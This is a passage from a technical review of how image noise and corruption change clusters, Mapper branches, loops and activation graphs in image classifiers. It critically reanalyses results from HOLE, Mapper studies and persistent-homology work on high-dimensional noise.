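| Salt-and-pepper noise | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| Speckle noise | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Poisson noise | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Uniform noise | 93.0% | 76.0% |

In the ResNet-50, some class bands were still visible under Gaussian noise, but the bands collapsed almost completely under salt-and-pepper noise. Athreya and Rosen report accuracies for speckle, Poisson and uniform noise but do not show the clusters.

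These descriptions are hard to compare because they were made by eye. The transformer under salt-and-pepper noise and the ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise have almost the same accuracy (62.0% and 63.0%), yet in one case most classes merge and in the other they partly survive. The different networks and types of noise may explain this, but the drawing could also contribute. HOLE sets a minimum and a maximum width for the bands, so if the widest band carries all 200 pictures, a band of ten is no wider than a band of one. The optional filter for small clusters would also hide any pictures that had individually separated from the rest.

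### Four corruptions from CIFAR-10-C

In the second experiment, Athreya and Rosen passed images from CIFAR-10-C through the same transformer and averaged the results over three probe sets. Global purity is the purity defined earlier, and per-class purity is another name for homogeneity. The last column is the score Q = 0.7 × global purity + 0.3 × per-class purity, computed here from the rounded values.

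| Corruption | Severity | Accuracy | Components | Global purity | Per-class purity | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 93.8% | 34 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 85.7% | 76 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
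| Motion blur | 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Fog | 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fog | 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| JPEG compression | 1 | 89.2% | 57 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 85.2% | 77 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Under Gaussian noise, the number of components rises from 33 to 128 and per-class purity falls from 0.87 to 0.37, while global purity stays between 0.93 and 0.96. The other corruptions show the same pattern, but more weakly. Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption splits the classes into small clusters rather than merging them.

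They also call Gaussian noise the most disruptive corruption and fog the mildest. Gaussian noise is the most disruptive at every severity, but fog is the mildest only up to severity 3. At severity 5, fog lowers accuracy more than motion blur or JPEG compression does, and its per-class purity is about the same as theirs.

### Merging and shattering in the same cloud

The two experiments share no noisy point cloud, so they don't contradict each other directly. The CIFAR-10-C test includes no salt-and-pepper noise, and the Gaussian noise in the first experiment did much less damage than Gaussian noise at severity 5, despite having the same nominal σ. Both descriptions could also be true of a single cloud, because they can refer to different values of ε.

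In the earlier example, the cats were at 0 and 1 and the trucks at 5 and 6. If noise moves the cats to 0 and 3 and the trucks to 5.5 and 8.5, no scale joins the two cats without also including a truck. Below ε = 2.5, each picture is its own cluster, so every cluster is pure but both classes are split. At 2.5, the cat at 3 joins the truck at 5.5, and at 3 all four pictures merge into one cluster.

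In HOLE's results on clean images, Athreya and Rosen's flow diagram for layer 9 of the transformer shows the classes converging rapidly into a single component. Their numerical analysis of the same layer gives 159 clusters, with a purity of 0.96 and a homogeneity of 0.23. This happens because the classes have not yet separated at this layer, not because noise has broken them up. A small ε therefore leaves fragments, and a larger one merges different classes.

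Under the strongest Gaussian noise, layer 11 has 128 clusters, a purity of 0.95 and a homogeneity of 0.37. Its cluster count and homogeneity fall between those of layers 9 and 10 on clean images. Noise probably removes the range of scales at which a class forms a single cluster separate from other classes. Whether classes then appear to merge or to break into many clusters depends on the scale at which the filtration is cut.

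### Why the choice of scale favours fragments

Athreya and Rosen report the CIFAR-10-C results at what they call the "middle filtration threshold". This is probably the scale with the highest Q, which their separate layer-by-layer analysis explicitly uses. That analysis and the clean row of the table both give 33 clusters, a purity of 0.96 and a homogeneity of 0.87. The median of the 199 merge scales is implausible because it would leave about 100 clusters under every condition.

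Choosing the scale by Q makes high purity almost inevitable, because complete fragmentation scores 0.715, as calculated earlier, while a single cluster of everything scores only 0.37. If noise destroyed all class structure, this rule would select fragments, and the result would look like shattering without mixing.

A clustering that keeps every class whole can score worse than one that puts each picture in its own cluster. If noise joined the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks, without splitting any class, purity would be 0.5 and homogeneity 1, so Q would be 0.65. The rule would instead select 200 single-picture clusters, which score 0.715. Because the selected clustering must score at least this much and homogeneity cannot exceed 1, its purity can never be lower than (0.715 − 0.3)/0.7 ≈ 0.59, however thoroughly the noise mixes the classes.

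The same arithmetic helps explain the first experiment. If seven whole classes formed one cluster and the other three stayed separate, purity would be 0.4 and Q would be 0.58. So a diagram with most of the pictures in one component cannot show the scale with the best Q. Its column must come from a larger ε, or the filter must have hidden many small clusters.

Athreya and Rosen recognise part of this effect. They prove that purity is highest under complete fragmentation, and use this to explain why global purity stays high on corrupted pictures. But the same result weakens their conclusion that the classes do not mix. Every cluster contains at least one picture of its majority class, so 128 clusters of 200 pictures have a purity of at least 128/200 = 0.64 even if the labels are random. For the 33 clean clusters, this minimum is only 0.165. The observed purity of 0.95 is well above 0.64, so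 the fragments do reflect the classes, but it is much weaker evidence of separation than the same figure would be for 33 clusters.

The weights in Q also matter. With equal weights, complete fragmentation would score 0.525 and complete merging 0.55, so neither extreme would have much advantage. The five merged pairs would score 0.75, higher than the 0.66 for the clustering reported for the strongest Gaussian noise. The table gives only one scale for each condition, so we can't tell whether the noisy activations contain a clustering like the five pairs.

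### Most of the fragments are single pictures

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, at least 110 of the 128 clusters in the table consist of a single picture. Per-class purity is 0.37, so the largest clusters of the ten classes together contain 0.37 × 200 = 74 pictures of their own class. These pictures occupy at most ten clusters, which leaves at most 126 pictures for at least 118 other clusters. Each of those clusters needs at least one picture, so at most eight of them can contain more than one.

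With noise, an average class keeps a core of about seven pictures, and at least eleven of the other thirteen end up alone. This is more accurate than Athreya and Rosen's description of each class as fragmenting into several small clusters. Clean pictures show a mild form of the same pattern. By the same calculation, at least 20 of the 26 or so outside their class's main cluster are alone.

Single-picture clusters can also hide mixing, because they are always pure. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, a purity of 0.95 means that ten pictures lie in clusters where another class has the majority. All ten are among the 90 or fewer pictures that still share a cluster, so at least 11% of those pictures are mixed in with another class. On clean pictures, the rate is at most 5% (eight of at least 168). Mixing among pictures that share a cluster therefore roughly doubled, although global purity hardly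 changed. Fog at severity 5 gives an even higher rate, at least 13%.

So some mixing occurs, but isolation is the larger effect at the selected scale. Noise may isolate a picture by pushing its activation away from its class into an empty region, or by lowering the ε that the rule selects, so that even pictures that have barely moved become separate. The table does not list the values of ε, so we cannot tell the two causes apart from it.

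Reanalyzing the same activations at the clean value of ε could distinguish between these explanations. Plotting purity against homogeneity over the whole filtration would also help. If the classes had truly shattered with little mixing, the fragments of each class would rejoin before meeting another class, so purity would stay high until homogeneity was also fairly high. If the classes had lost their separation, purity would fall before the fragments came together. Another simple measure is the share of images that join a member of another class before joining any member of their own.

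### Which clusters survive

The ten clean probe sets have between 18 and 52 components each, and this range is the baseline for the component counts. Athreya and Rosen took the baseline counts at the "first filtration threshold", so the comparison is approximate, although their mean of 34 is close to the 33 in the table.

Motion blur at severity 1 and fog at severities 1 and 3 are indistinguishable from clean pictures by this standard. They have 30 to 34 components and per-class purities of 0.83 to 0.88. The clean value of 0.87 is approximate. In another clean run, the baseline for an experiment on compressing the network, homogeneity at layer 11 was 0.85. The other nine corrupted conditions have at least 57 components, more than any of the ten clean sets.

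Class clusters survive light Gaussian noise, but they hold fewer pictures. At severity 1, the main cluster of a class contains about 14 of its 20 pictures on average, compared with 17 when the pictures are clean, and more than twice as many pictures fall outside it. The coherent bands in the first experiment, where accuracy was similar, also suggest that the clusters survive.

At severity 5, a class no longer forms one cluster under any of the four corruptions. The average core contains 10 or 11 of 20 pictures under blur, fog and JPEG compression, and 7 under Gaussian noise. Because these are averages, some classes could be almost intact and others completely scattered.

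Per-class purity falls unevenly under Gaussian noise. It drops by 0.18 between clean pictures and σ = 0.04, and by 0.20 between severities 3 and 5, where σ rises only from 0.08 to 0.10. Accuracy falls by about seven percentage points in both steps. Single linkage can cause a sudden drop like the second one, because a cluster held together by a chain of neighbours loses a large part when one link breaks. The selection rule can also cause one by switching from a coarse clustering to a finer one with almost the same Q. Global purity rises slightly over the same step, from 0.93 to 0.95, which fits such a switch, but the rise amounts to only four pictures per probe set.

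The type of corruption seems to matter less than the amount of damage. Gaussian noise and JPEG compression at severity 1 lead to similar accuracies (88.7% and 89.2%) and numbers of components (58 and 57). Motion blur and JPEG compression at severity 3 produce 76 and 77 components. Fog lowers contrast across the whole picture, yet at severity 5 it leads to almost the same accuracy as Gaussian noise at severity 3, and per-class purity is similar (0.53 for fog and 0.57 for noise).

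All of these numbers come from one fine-tuned transformer. Another fine-tuning run of the same architecture changed the number of components for clean images sevenfold, so the noise severity at which clusters break up could easily differ between networks.

### Why the transformer tolerates more noise

In HOLE, Gaussian noise lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points and the transformer's by only 4.5. Most comparisons on ImageNet-C show a difference in the same direction. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 pretrained networks at severities 2 and 5. The base-size vision transformer had an average error of 58.6%, compared with 65.5% for a ResNet-50, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean images (75.7% and 76.0%).

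Pretraining explains part of the difference. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared networks pretrained on datasets of different sizes. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Wider ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million pictures | 52.2% | 46.1% | 51.1% |
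| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million pictures | 65.8% | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| JFT-300M, 300 million pictures | 67.7% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

On corrupted pictures, the transformer's accuracy lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 grows from 6 to 16 percentage points as the pretraining data increase. HOLE's transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for which the lead is 13 points. Model size also matters. The ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and the ordinary ResNet-50 has 23 million. The wider ResNet-50, with 207 million, closes about half of the 13-point gap when pretrained on the same data. It is as accurate as the transformer on clean pictures (84.1% and 84.0%) but still six points worse on corrupted ones.

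That remaining gap suggests that the architecture also plays a role. Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by training a small transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar capacity with the same settings. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the transformer still did better on ImageNet-C, an advantage attributed after further tests to self-attention, the mechanism that combines information from different patches.

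Morrison and colleagues instead link robustness to a preference for shape over texture. They used pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. When their base-size transformer's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 49% of the time, compared with 26% for the ResNet-50. But their smallest Swin transformer, which applies attention within shifting windows, matched the shape only 25% of the time, and its average error of 50.7% was still far below the ResNet-50's, so shape preference cannot be the whole explanation.

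The first layers may matter too. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained networks with Gaussian noise and argue that large filters in the first layer average the noise out. They prove that the noise energy passing through a smoothing filter of width k is at most a constant divided by k². A ViT-B/16 reads patches 16 pixels wide, while the first filters of a ResNet-50 are 7 pixels wide. If both only averaged their inputs, the transformer would let through (7/16)² ≈ 0.19 times as much noise energy as the ResNet.

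Learned filters need not average, however. The first layer of a ViT-B/16 converts the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers in a patch into 768 outputs, which is enough to preserve every detail, including the noise. Kim and colleagues' results on patch size also depend on how one measures robustness. They rank all the networks by accuracy with and without noise and count how many places each one gains under noise. Networks with larger patches gain more places, but they also rank lower without noise. Judged by the drop in accuracy, larger patches did slightly worse in one series of base-size transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Noise lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points with patches 8 pixels wide, 13.3 points with 16 and 15.4 points with 32.

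Kim and colleagues' evidence on pooling is more convincing because they changed one part of the network at a time. A ResNet-50 normally shrinks its early activations by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. A ViT-B/16 has no max pooling. Noise raises the largest value on average, whereas averaging lets positive and negative errors cancel. Replacing max pooling with average pooling improved test accuracy under Gaussian noise on all five datasets, from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds. Isolated bright specks could especially harm a layer that selects the largest value. That would fit the ResNet-50's failure under salt-and-pepper noise, but Kim and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise.

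How well the first layer averages out noise also depends on how coarse the noise is. If Athreya and Rosen added their own noise after enlarging the images, each patch contained 256 independent draws per colour. A patch in CIFAR-10-C covers only about five original pixels, so there is much less to average. The transformer would then lose some of its advantage on CIFAR-10-C, but this is untested because Athreya and Rosen did not run the ResNet-50 on those images.

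HOLE's comparison cannot separate these causes because the two networks differ in architecture, size and fine-tuning. The transformer was fine-tuned on 5,000 pictures and the ResNet-50 on 15,000. The ResNet-50 was also less accurate on clean pictures, and its classes were less distinct.

### An accuracy of exactly 10%

The ResNet-50 probably gave nearly every picture the same label under salt-and-pepper noise, and did the same under Poisson noise, because its accuracy was exactly 10.0% in both tests. On a probe set with 20 pictures from each of ten classes, a network that gives every picture the same label gets exactly 20 of 200 right. Independent random guesses would get exactly 20 right only about 9% of the time in one test, and less than 1% of the time in both.

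If noise dominates the activations, all the pictures produce similar vectors whatever they show, which would explain why the clusters collapse almost completely. In that case, we can learn little from the collapse about how class clusters deform under moderate noise.

The Poisson result is particularly odd, because Poisson noise lowered the transformer's accuracy by only two percentage points more than Gaussian noise did. One possible explanation is that the two networks received noise of different strengths. As calculated earlier, the same Poisson formula gives noise 16 times stronger on pixel values from 0 to 1 than on values from 0 to 255. The stronger noise could easily make a ResNet-50 give every picture the same answer, but a transformer could hardly classify 89.5% of pictures correctly under it.

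A similar error could affect salt-and-pepper noise. If the software inserted the value 255 into a picture already scaled to 0–1, each white speck would be 255 times the maximum brightness. This is unlikely for the transformer, given its 62.0%, but the ResNet-50 may have had a different preprocessing pipeline.

The ResNet-50 may also be more fragile. It rescales its activations using averages and variances recorded during training, which no longer fit when noise changes the typical size of the activations. A vision transformer recomputes these statistics for every input. One could save the corrupted pictures as image files and give the same files to both networks, increasing the noise in small steps, to distinguish fragility from a mismatch in the noise. If the ResNet-50 still failed abruptly, its activations just before the failure would show whether its classes merge or lose their members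 one by one.

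## Branches and loops under noise

HOLE's cluster measures show which images belong together, but not how the images within a class are arranged. A class might form a compact clump, or a long arm that begins among the other classes and ends far from them. The Mapper algorithm can display such arms as branches of a graph, and Purvine and colleagues used it to examine how noise affects them. Much less is known about loops. Theory predicts that some kinds of noise hide them, but hardly anyone has looked for them in image classifiers' activations.

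### How Mapper builds a graph

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced Mapper in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*. It requires a filter function, which assigns one number to every point, and has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the filter into overlapping intervals.
2. For each interval, collect the points whose filter values lie in it.
3. Cluster each collection separately and draw a node for every cluster.
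4. Join two nodes with an edge if their clusters share a point.

The overlap is essential, because without it no point would belong to two collections and the graph would have no edges.

In one example, Singh and colleagues take points from a noisy circle and use the distance from the leftmost point as the filter. The nearest and farthest intervals each contain one cluster. The middle intervals each contain two, one on the upper arc and one on the lower, so the resulting graph is a ring.

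Purvine and colleagues use the length of each activation vector as the filter, so each interval selects a shell around the origin. Suppose that cats lie along one axis of a plane and trucks along the other, at all lengths from 0 to 4, and that the clustering step joins points up to 3 apart. At length r, the cats and trucks are r√2 apart, so they form one mixed cluster up to r ≈ 2.1 and two pure clusters beyond that. The graph is a stem that forks into a cat branch and a truck branch.

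A branch with a single label therefore means the network's strong responses to that class have their own direction. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues found a central region of mixed nodes with short vectors, and single-class branches with longer vectors extending from it. The branches were less distinct in earlier layers. A class's weaker activations can stay in the mixed centre even when its stronger ones form a branch, so a class could have a clear branch but low homogeneity in HOLE's sense.

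### Gaussian noise on 50,000 images

To test the branches, Purvine and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with standard deviations up to σ = 0.3. They built Mapper graphs from the last convolutional layer in three ways. The first used the activations at every position in the image. The second used only the position that responds to the most foreground pixels, and the third used the top five such positions. A segmentation program identified the foreground pixels.

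At σ = 0.1, the graphs looked stable. As σ increased, the branches faded both in the graphs built from every position and in those built from one foreground position. With five foreground positions per image, the branching was still good at σ = 0.3. Purvine and colleagues suggest that this choice of activations may be more robust to noise.

The representations may have been stable at σ = 0.1 because the noise was much weaker than noise with the same σ in CIFAR-10-C. The ResNet-18 takes normalised images, and the paper does not specify whether the noise was added before or after normalisation. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so σ = 0.1 after normalisation would be only about 0.025 on the original scale, below the mildest level in CIFAR-10-C. Even σ = 0.3 would be only about 0.075. If the noise was added before normalisation, the stability is more surprising,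 because σ = 0.1 is the highest severity of Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, at which HOLE's transformer kept only about seven of a class's 20 images in one cluster.

The choice of images also makes stability more likely, because the network was trained to classify clean versions of them. With 50,000 images, a branch can stay connected through many intermediate points, whereas HOLE uses only 20 images per class.

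Purvine and colleagues judged the noisy graphs by eye. They defined a purity score for nodes, 1 divided by the number of classes in the node, but reported it only for clean images. This score is much stricter than HOLE's purity, which would give a node with 99 deer and one horse 0.99 instead of 0.5. Even on clean images, no class averaged above 0.6. Reporting the score at each noise level would have shown whether the branches lost their class identity or only their visible shape.

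The experiment used one trained network and one type of noise. Purvine and colleagues found similar branches in four networks on clean ImageNet pictures, but did not add noise to those pictures. Salt-and-pepper noise, which damaged HOLE's clusters more than Gaussian noise did, has not been tested on Mapper graphs of activations.

### How fixed settings can change the graph

For the clustering step, Purvine and colleagues used DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and leaves out isolated points. They required five points within the radius. To choose the radius for each clean point cloud, they plotted the sorted distances to the fifth-nearest neighbour and took the distance where the curve bends sharply. They reused each clean cloud's radius for its noisy versions so that the graphs would be comparable.

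With a fixed radius, noise can change the graph even if the cloud keeps its shape. In the example of cats and trucks, suppose noise halves the length of every activation. The arms now end at length 2, where the classes are 2.8 apart. This is less than the radius of 3, so the fork disappears. If noise instead spread the points of an arm too far apart, DBSCAN would discard them and the branch would disappear.

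Choosing a new radius for each noise level would correct for changes in size but could hide a real loss of density. Studies should therefore report results for both a fixed radius and one chosen at each noise level, as with HOLE's scale ε.

The settings might also contribute to the apparent robustness of the five foreground positions. That cloud has five times as many points as the one with a single foreground position and a slightly larger radius (11.00 versus 10.65), so its points are less likely to lose their neighbours. But density cannot be the whole explanation, because the cloud with every position has even more points and its branches still faded. That cloud also has a smaller radius (8.52) and includes the background.

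The graph also depends on the intervals. Purvine and colleagues used 40 intervals with 25% overlap. If noise produced one activation vector twice as long as any other, dividing the new range into 40 equal intervals would make each about twice as wide. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing explanations of model predictions, shows that too few intervals can leave very few nodes, while many narrow intervals or too little overlap can give a loosely connected graph with many nodes.

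In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019) measure this sensitivity by comparing the Mapper outputs from different samples of the same data and averaging the differences. Instability tends to be high where a small change in the settings alters the structure of the graph, so they recommend settings at which instability has a local minimum. The same calculation on clean images would provide a baseline for judging graphs built from noisy ones.

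Newer methods could also replace the comparison by eye. *TopoAlign* (2026) matches regions of two Mapper graphs whose points correspond. In a test on CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a shared space, it found 24 local alignments across 5,000 image-caption pairs. Eight of these matched a single structure in one graph to a single structure in the other, and three involved a structure that vanished in the other graph. Each noisy image likewise has a clean original, so the method could be used to count how many branches survive, split or vanish under noise.

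### Why noise in many dimensions hides a loop

Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of every point in a d-dimensional cloud. For two points x and y with noise e and e′, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) show in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* that the average squared distance becomes

‖x − y‖² + 2dσ².

The difference between two independent noise values has variance 2σ² in each of the d coordinates. The noise therefore adds 2dσ², on average, to the squared distance between every pair of points, however far apart they were.

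The effect of noise on a loop depends on the number of dimensions. For 120 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears in the Vietoris-Rips filtration at a scale of 0.05, when neighbouring points connect. It disappears at √3 ≈ 1.73, when points a third of the way round connect and triangles first span the circle. The table gives the root-mean-square values of these two distances with noise of σ = 0.1.

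| Distance | No noise | 2 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring points | 0.05 | 0.21 | 4.47 |
| Points a third of the way round | 1.73 | 1.74 | 4.80 |
| Difference | 1.68 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| Ratio | 33 | 8.4 | 1.07 |

In two dimensions, 2dσ² is 0.04 and the loop remains prominent. Its persistence would be somewhat lower than the value in the table, because stray points inside the circle help fill it early. In 1,000 dimensions, 2dσ² is 20, far more than the largest squared distance on the clean circle, which is 4. All distances become similar, and the loop's persistence shrinks to about 0.32. Individual distances also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so false loops can have a persistence not much lower than the real loop's.

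Subtracting 20 from every squared distance would restore the typical distances, but it would not remove the random variation. At σ = 0.1, the squared distance between neighbouring points varies by about 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions and 2.8 in 10,000. The clean loop appears and disappears at squared distances only 3 apart, so in 10,000 dimensions the random variation is about as large as that gap.

Adding dimensions harms the loop only because each one adds noise. In the 1,000-dimensional example, each point moves by about 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2, more than three times the radius of the circle. If the total displacement stayed as small as in two dimensions, 2dσ² would still be 0.04 and the loop would survive. The stability theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop survives here because the perturbation is so large.

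Cosine distance does not solve the problem, because independent noise also pushes vectors towards right angles with one another. Athreya and Rosen argue that cosine distance remains stable regardless of dimension. But with the circle centred on the origin, noise in 1,000 dimensions raises the average squared length of each vector from 1 to 11 and leaves the dot products between vectors unchanged on average, so cosine similarities shrink by a factor of about 11. The cosine distance between neighbours rises from almost 0 to 0.91, and the distance between points a third of the circle apart falls from 1.5 to 1.05.

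### What happens to the persistence diagram

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka and colleagues prove more general results for a fixed number of points as the dimension d grows without limit. In the Vietoris-Rips filtration, the bottleneck distance between the clean and noisy diagrams grows in proportion to √d for clusters, because every merge moves to a larger scale, but remains bounded for loops.

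Loops can be unstable even when their bottleneck distance is bounded. In the circle example, the clean loop (0.05, 1.73) and the noisy one (4.47, 4.80) are 4.42 apart. Matching both to the diagonal instead gives a distance of only 0.84, half the clean loop's persistence. Ignoring any false loops, the bottleneck distance is therefore 0.84, the same as if noise had erased the loop.

Hiraoka and colleagues also examine a remedy, normalised principal component analysis, which projects the cloud onto a few main directions and rescales them. This stops the points of the diagram from moving ever farther away as the dimension increases, but their proof shows that noise dominates the projected data in very high dimensions, so the method does not recover the original loops. Damrich and colleagues found that principal component analysis, with or without rescaling, works poorly unless one knows how many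 directions to keep.

### Distances based on random walks

Damrich and colleagues tested how much noise loop detection can tolerate, using 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in up to 50 dimensions. Their detection score is the difference in persistence between the two most persistent loops, divided by the larger persistence. They set the score to zero if every loop dies at less than 1.25 times the scale at which it is born.

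With Euclidean distance in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at about σ = 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, the loop was undetectable above about 30 dimensions. In both cases, the formula for squared distances predicts a death-to-birth ratio of about 1.3, close to the paper's cut-off of 1.25. Random variation could easily account for the difference.

Nearest neighbours remain informative even when all distances are similar. Damrich and colleagues therefore link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances with random walks on the resulting graph, using measures such as effective resistance and diffusion distance. Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a walk takes to get from one point to another and back. Diffusion distance compares where walks from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A single false link across the circle has little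 effect on either measure, because most walks do not use it.

Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the circle at noise levels where Euclidean distance failed. They also did better on six datasets of single-cell gene activity with known loops. On a torus in 50 dimensions, however, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, although denser sampling helped. Both measures eventually failed as the dimension increased, and Damrich and colleagues have no proof of when the measures work.

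Some other remedies helped little. Distance-to-a-measure, the method that protected a digit's hole from a stray pixel, failed on the 50-dimensional circle at lower noise than Euclidean distance did. It is designed for a few outliers, whereas high-dimensional noise moves every point. Shortest-path distance on the neighbour graph, which HOLE offers as an option, improved results only modestly, probably because one false link can create a shortcut across the loop.

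### Noise that has passed through a network

These results concern noise that is independent in each coordinate of the point cloud. Image noise is independent in each pixel, but a network filters, combines and rescales it. The resulting changes in the activations can be correlated, depend on the image, and lie mostly in a few directions.

These properties can matter more than the size of the change. Suppose every point on the circle moves by about 3.2. If all the points move in the same direction, the Euclidean distances between them stay the same, so the loop survives. If each point moves independently in 1,000 dimensions, the loop's persistence falls to about 0.32. If each point moves independently within the plane of the circle, the points scatter over a region much larger than the circle and the loop disappears.

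HOLE provides tentative evidence that image noise does not act like independent noise on activations. Classes merged earlier under Gaussian noise, and Athreya and Rosen conclude from this that the noise reduced the effective distances between classes. Independent noise on the activations would instead increase all Euclidean distances on average, and also all cosine distances below 1. The evidence is weak because they judged the merging from flow diagrams.

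One could test this by replacing each activation's displacement with random noise of the same length and comparing the two persistence diagrams. Similar diagrams would mean that the high-dimensional theory describes the effects of image noise well, while a difference would mean that the network's own response to the noise matters more.

### The evidence on loops

No published study appears to measure how image corruption changes the loops in a classifier's activations. Athreya and Rosen, who saw no use for loops in interpreting classifiers and left them out of HOLE, note that loops have proved useful for examining large language models. The closest studies concern either the images themselves or clean inputs:

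- Guss and Salakhutdinov, in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018), found loops in classes of CIFAR-10 images and linked them to cars photographed from different angles. They first reduced the images to three dimensions, which could have created or removed loops.
- Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, trained a small network to recognise points on a twisted torus. Similar loops remained in the first two layers but had much shorter lifetimes. Shahidullah calls the results inconclusive.
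- Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) report in *LocaLeJEPA* that their training method for image networks preserves known circular features of the data. Their comparison is between training methods.

*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measures loops in a ResNet-18, but the noise is in the training labels, not in the images.

A useful experiment would start with images that should form a loop, such as photographs of one object from all sides. If the clean activations contained a long H1 bar, researchers could add noise in small steps and track that bar. Random CIFAR-10 images are less suitable because they aren't known to form a loop.

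Repeated draws of the noise would help explain any loss. Averaging an image's activations over 100 independent draws reduces the variance of the random part 100-fold but keeps any systematic shift. In the 1,000-dimensional circle example, this would lower 2dσ² from 20 to 0.2, and the loop would again persist from about 0.45 to 1.79. If averaging restored the loop in a real network, random scatter had hidden it; otherwise, the noise had systematically changed how the network represents the different views.

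## The activation graph of a single image

A single image gives only one point in a cloud of activations, and one point has no clusters, branches or loops, so some researchers study the activation graph instead. Its nodes are the network's units, and its edges are the connections between units in neighbouring layers. The edge weights depend on the image, so researchers can analyse one image at a time, without a probe set or the image's label.

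The edge from unit i in one layer to unit j in the next has the weight

|W(j, i) × x(i)|,

where x(i) is the activation of unit i and W(j, i) is the learned weight of the connection. An edge is heavy when an active unit has a strong connection to the next layer, whether that connection raises or lowers the next unit's activation. All edges from an inactive unit have weight zero.

Noise can change every graph without changing the Euclidean distances in the cloud, for example by adding the same vector to every image's activations.

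### Subgraphs in altered images

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) combined all layers into one graph for each image. They added the edges from heaviest to lightest and used persistent homology to record when connected components appeared and merged. They also kept the edges of each component, which gave a set of subgraphs running through the network.

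These subgraphs contain much of the information about an image's class. A support vector machine that used only the subgraphs classified 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network itself. For a second network with a different nonlinear function, the two accuracies were almost equal (89.1% and 88.8%).

Gebhart and colleagues then used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. The networks misclassified all of these images, but the support vector machine recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and dataset. Much of an image's subgraph structure can therefore survive a change that alters the network's prediction. Most adversarial images activated more edges than their originals, but the extra edges did not match the subgraphs of the wrongly predicted class.

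For comparison, Gebhart and colleagues added Gaussian noise of the same overall size as each adversarial change. The noise also changed the number of edges and components. Adversarial changes are deliberately small, so we can learn little from this comparison about noise strong enough to see.

### How Topological Uncertainty works

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, use activation graphs to score how unusual a network's response to an image is. The method has six steps:

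1. Run the image through the network, note the predicted class, and build a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers.
2. In each graph, find the maximum spanning tree, which is the loop-free set of edges that connects all the units and has the largest total weight.
3. Sort the tree's edge weights from largest to smallest.
4. Do the same for the training images and average their sorted lists, position by position, within each predicted class.
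5. For each layer, compute the distance between the new image's list and the average list for its predicted class.
6. Take the mean of these distances over the layers.

The sorted list is the graph's H0 persistence diagram, because each edge of the tree marks the weight at which two components merge. If the new list is w₁, …, w_N and the average list is m₁, …, m_N, the distance is

√(((w₁ − m₁)² + … + (w_N − m_N)²) / N).

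Suppose a layer has two input units, with activations 1 and 2, and two output units, A and B. The first input unit connects to A with weight 3 and to B with weight −2, and the second connects to A with weight 2 and to B with weight 0.2. The four edges therefore have weights 3, 2, 4 and 0.4. The three heaviest edges connect all four units. The lightest would only close a loop, so it is left out, and the sorted list is (4, 3, 2). If the average list for the predicted class is (5, 4, 1), the two lists differ by 1 at every position, and the distance is 1.

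Suppose noise raises the second unit's activation from 2 to 5. That unit's edges grow to 10 and 1, the list becomes (10, 3, 2), and the distance rises to √((25 + 1 + 1)/3) = 3. If the network's only other graph had a distance of 1, the Topological Uncertainty would be 2.

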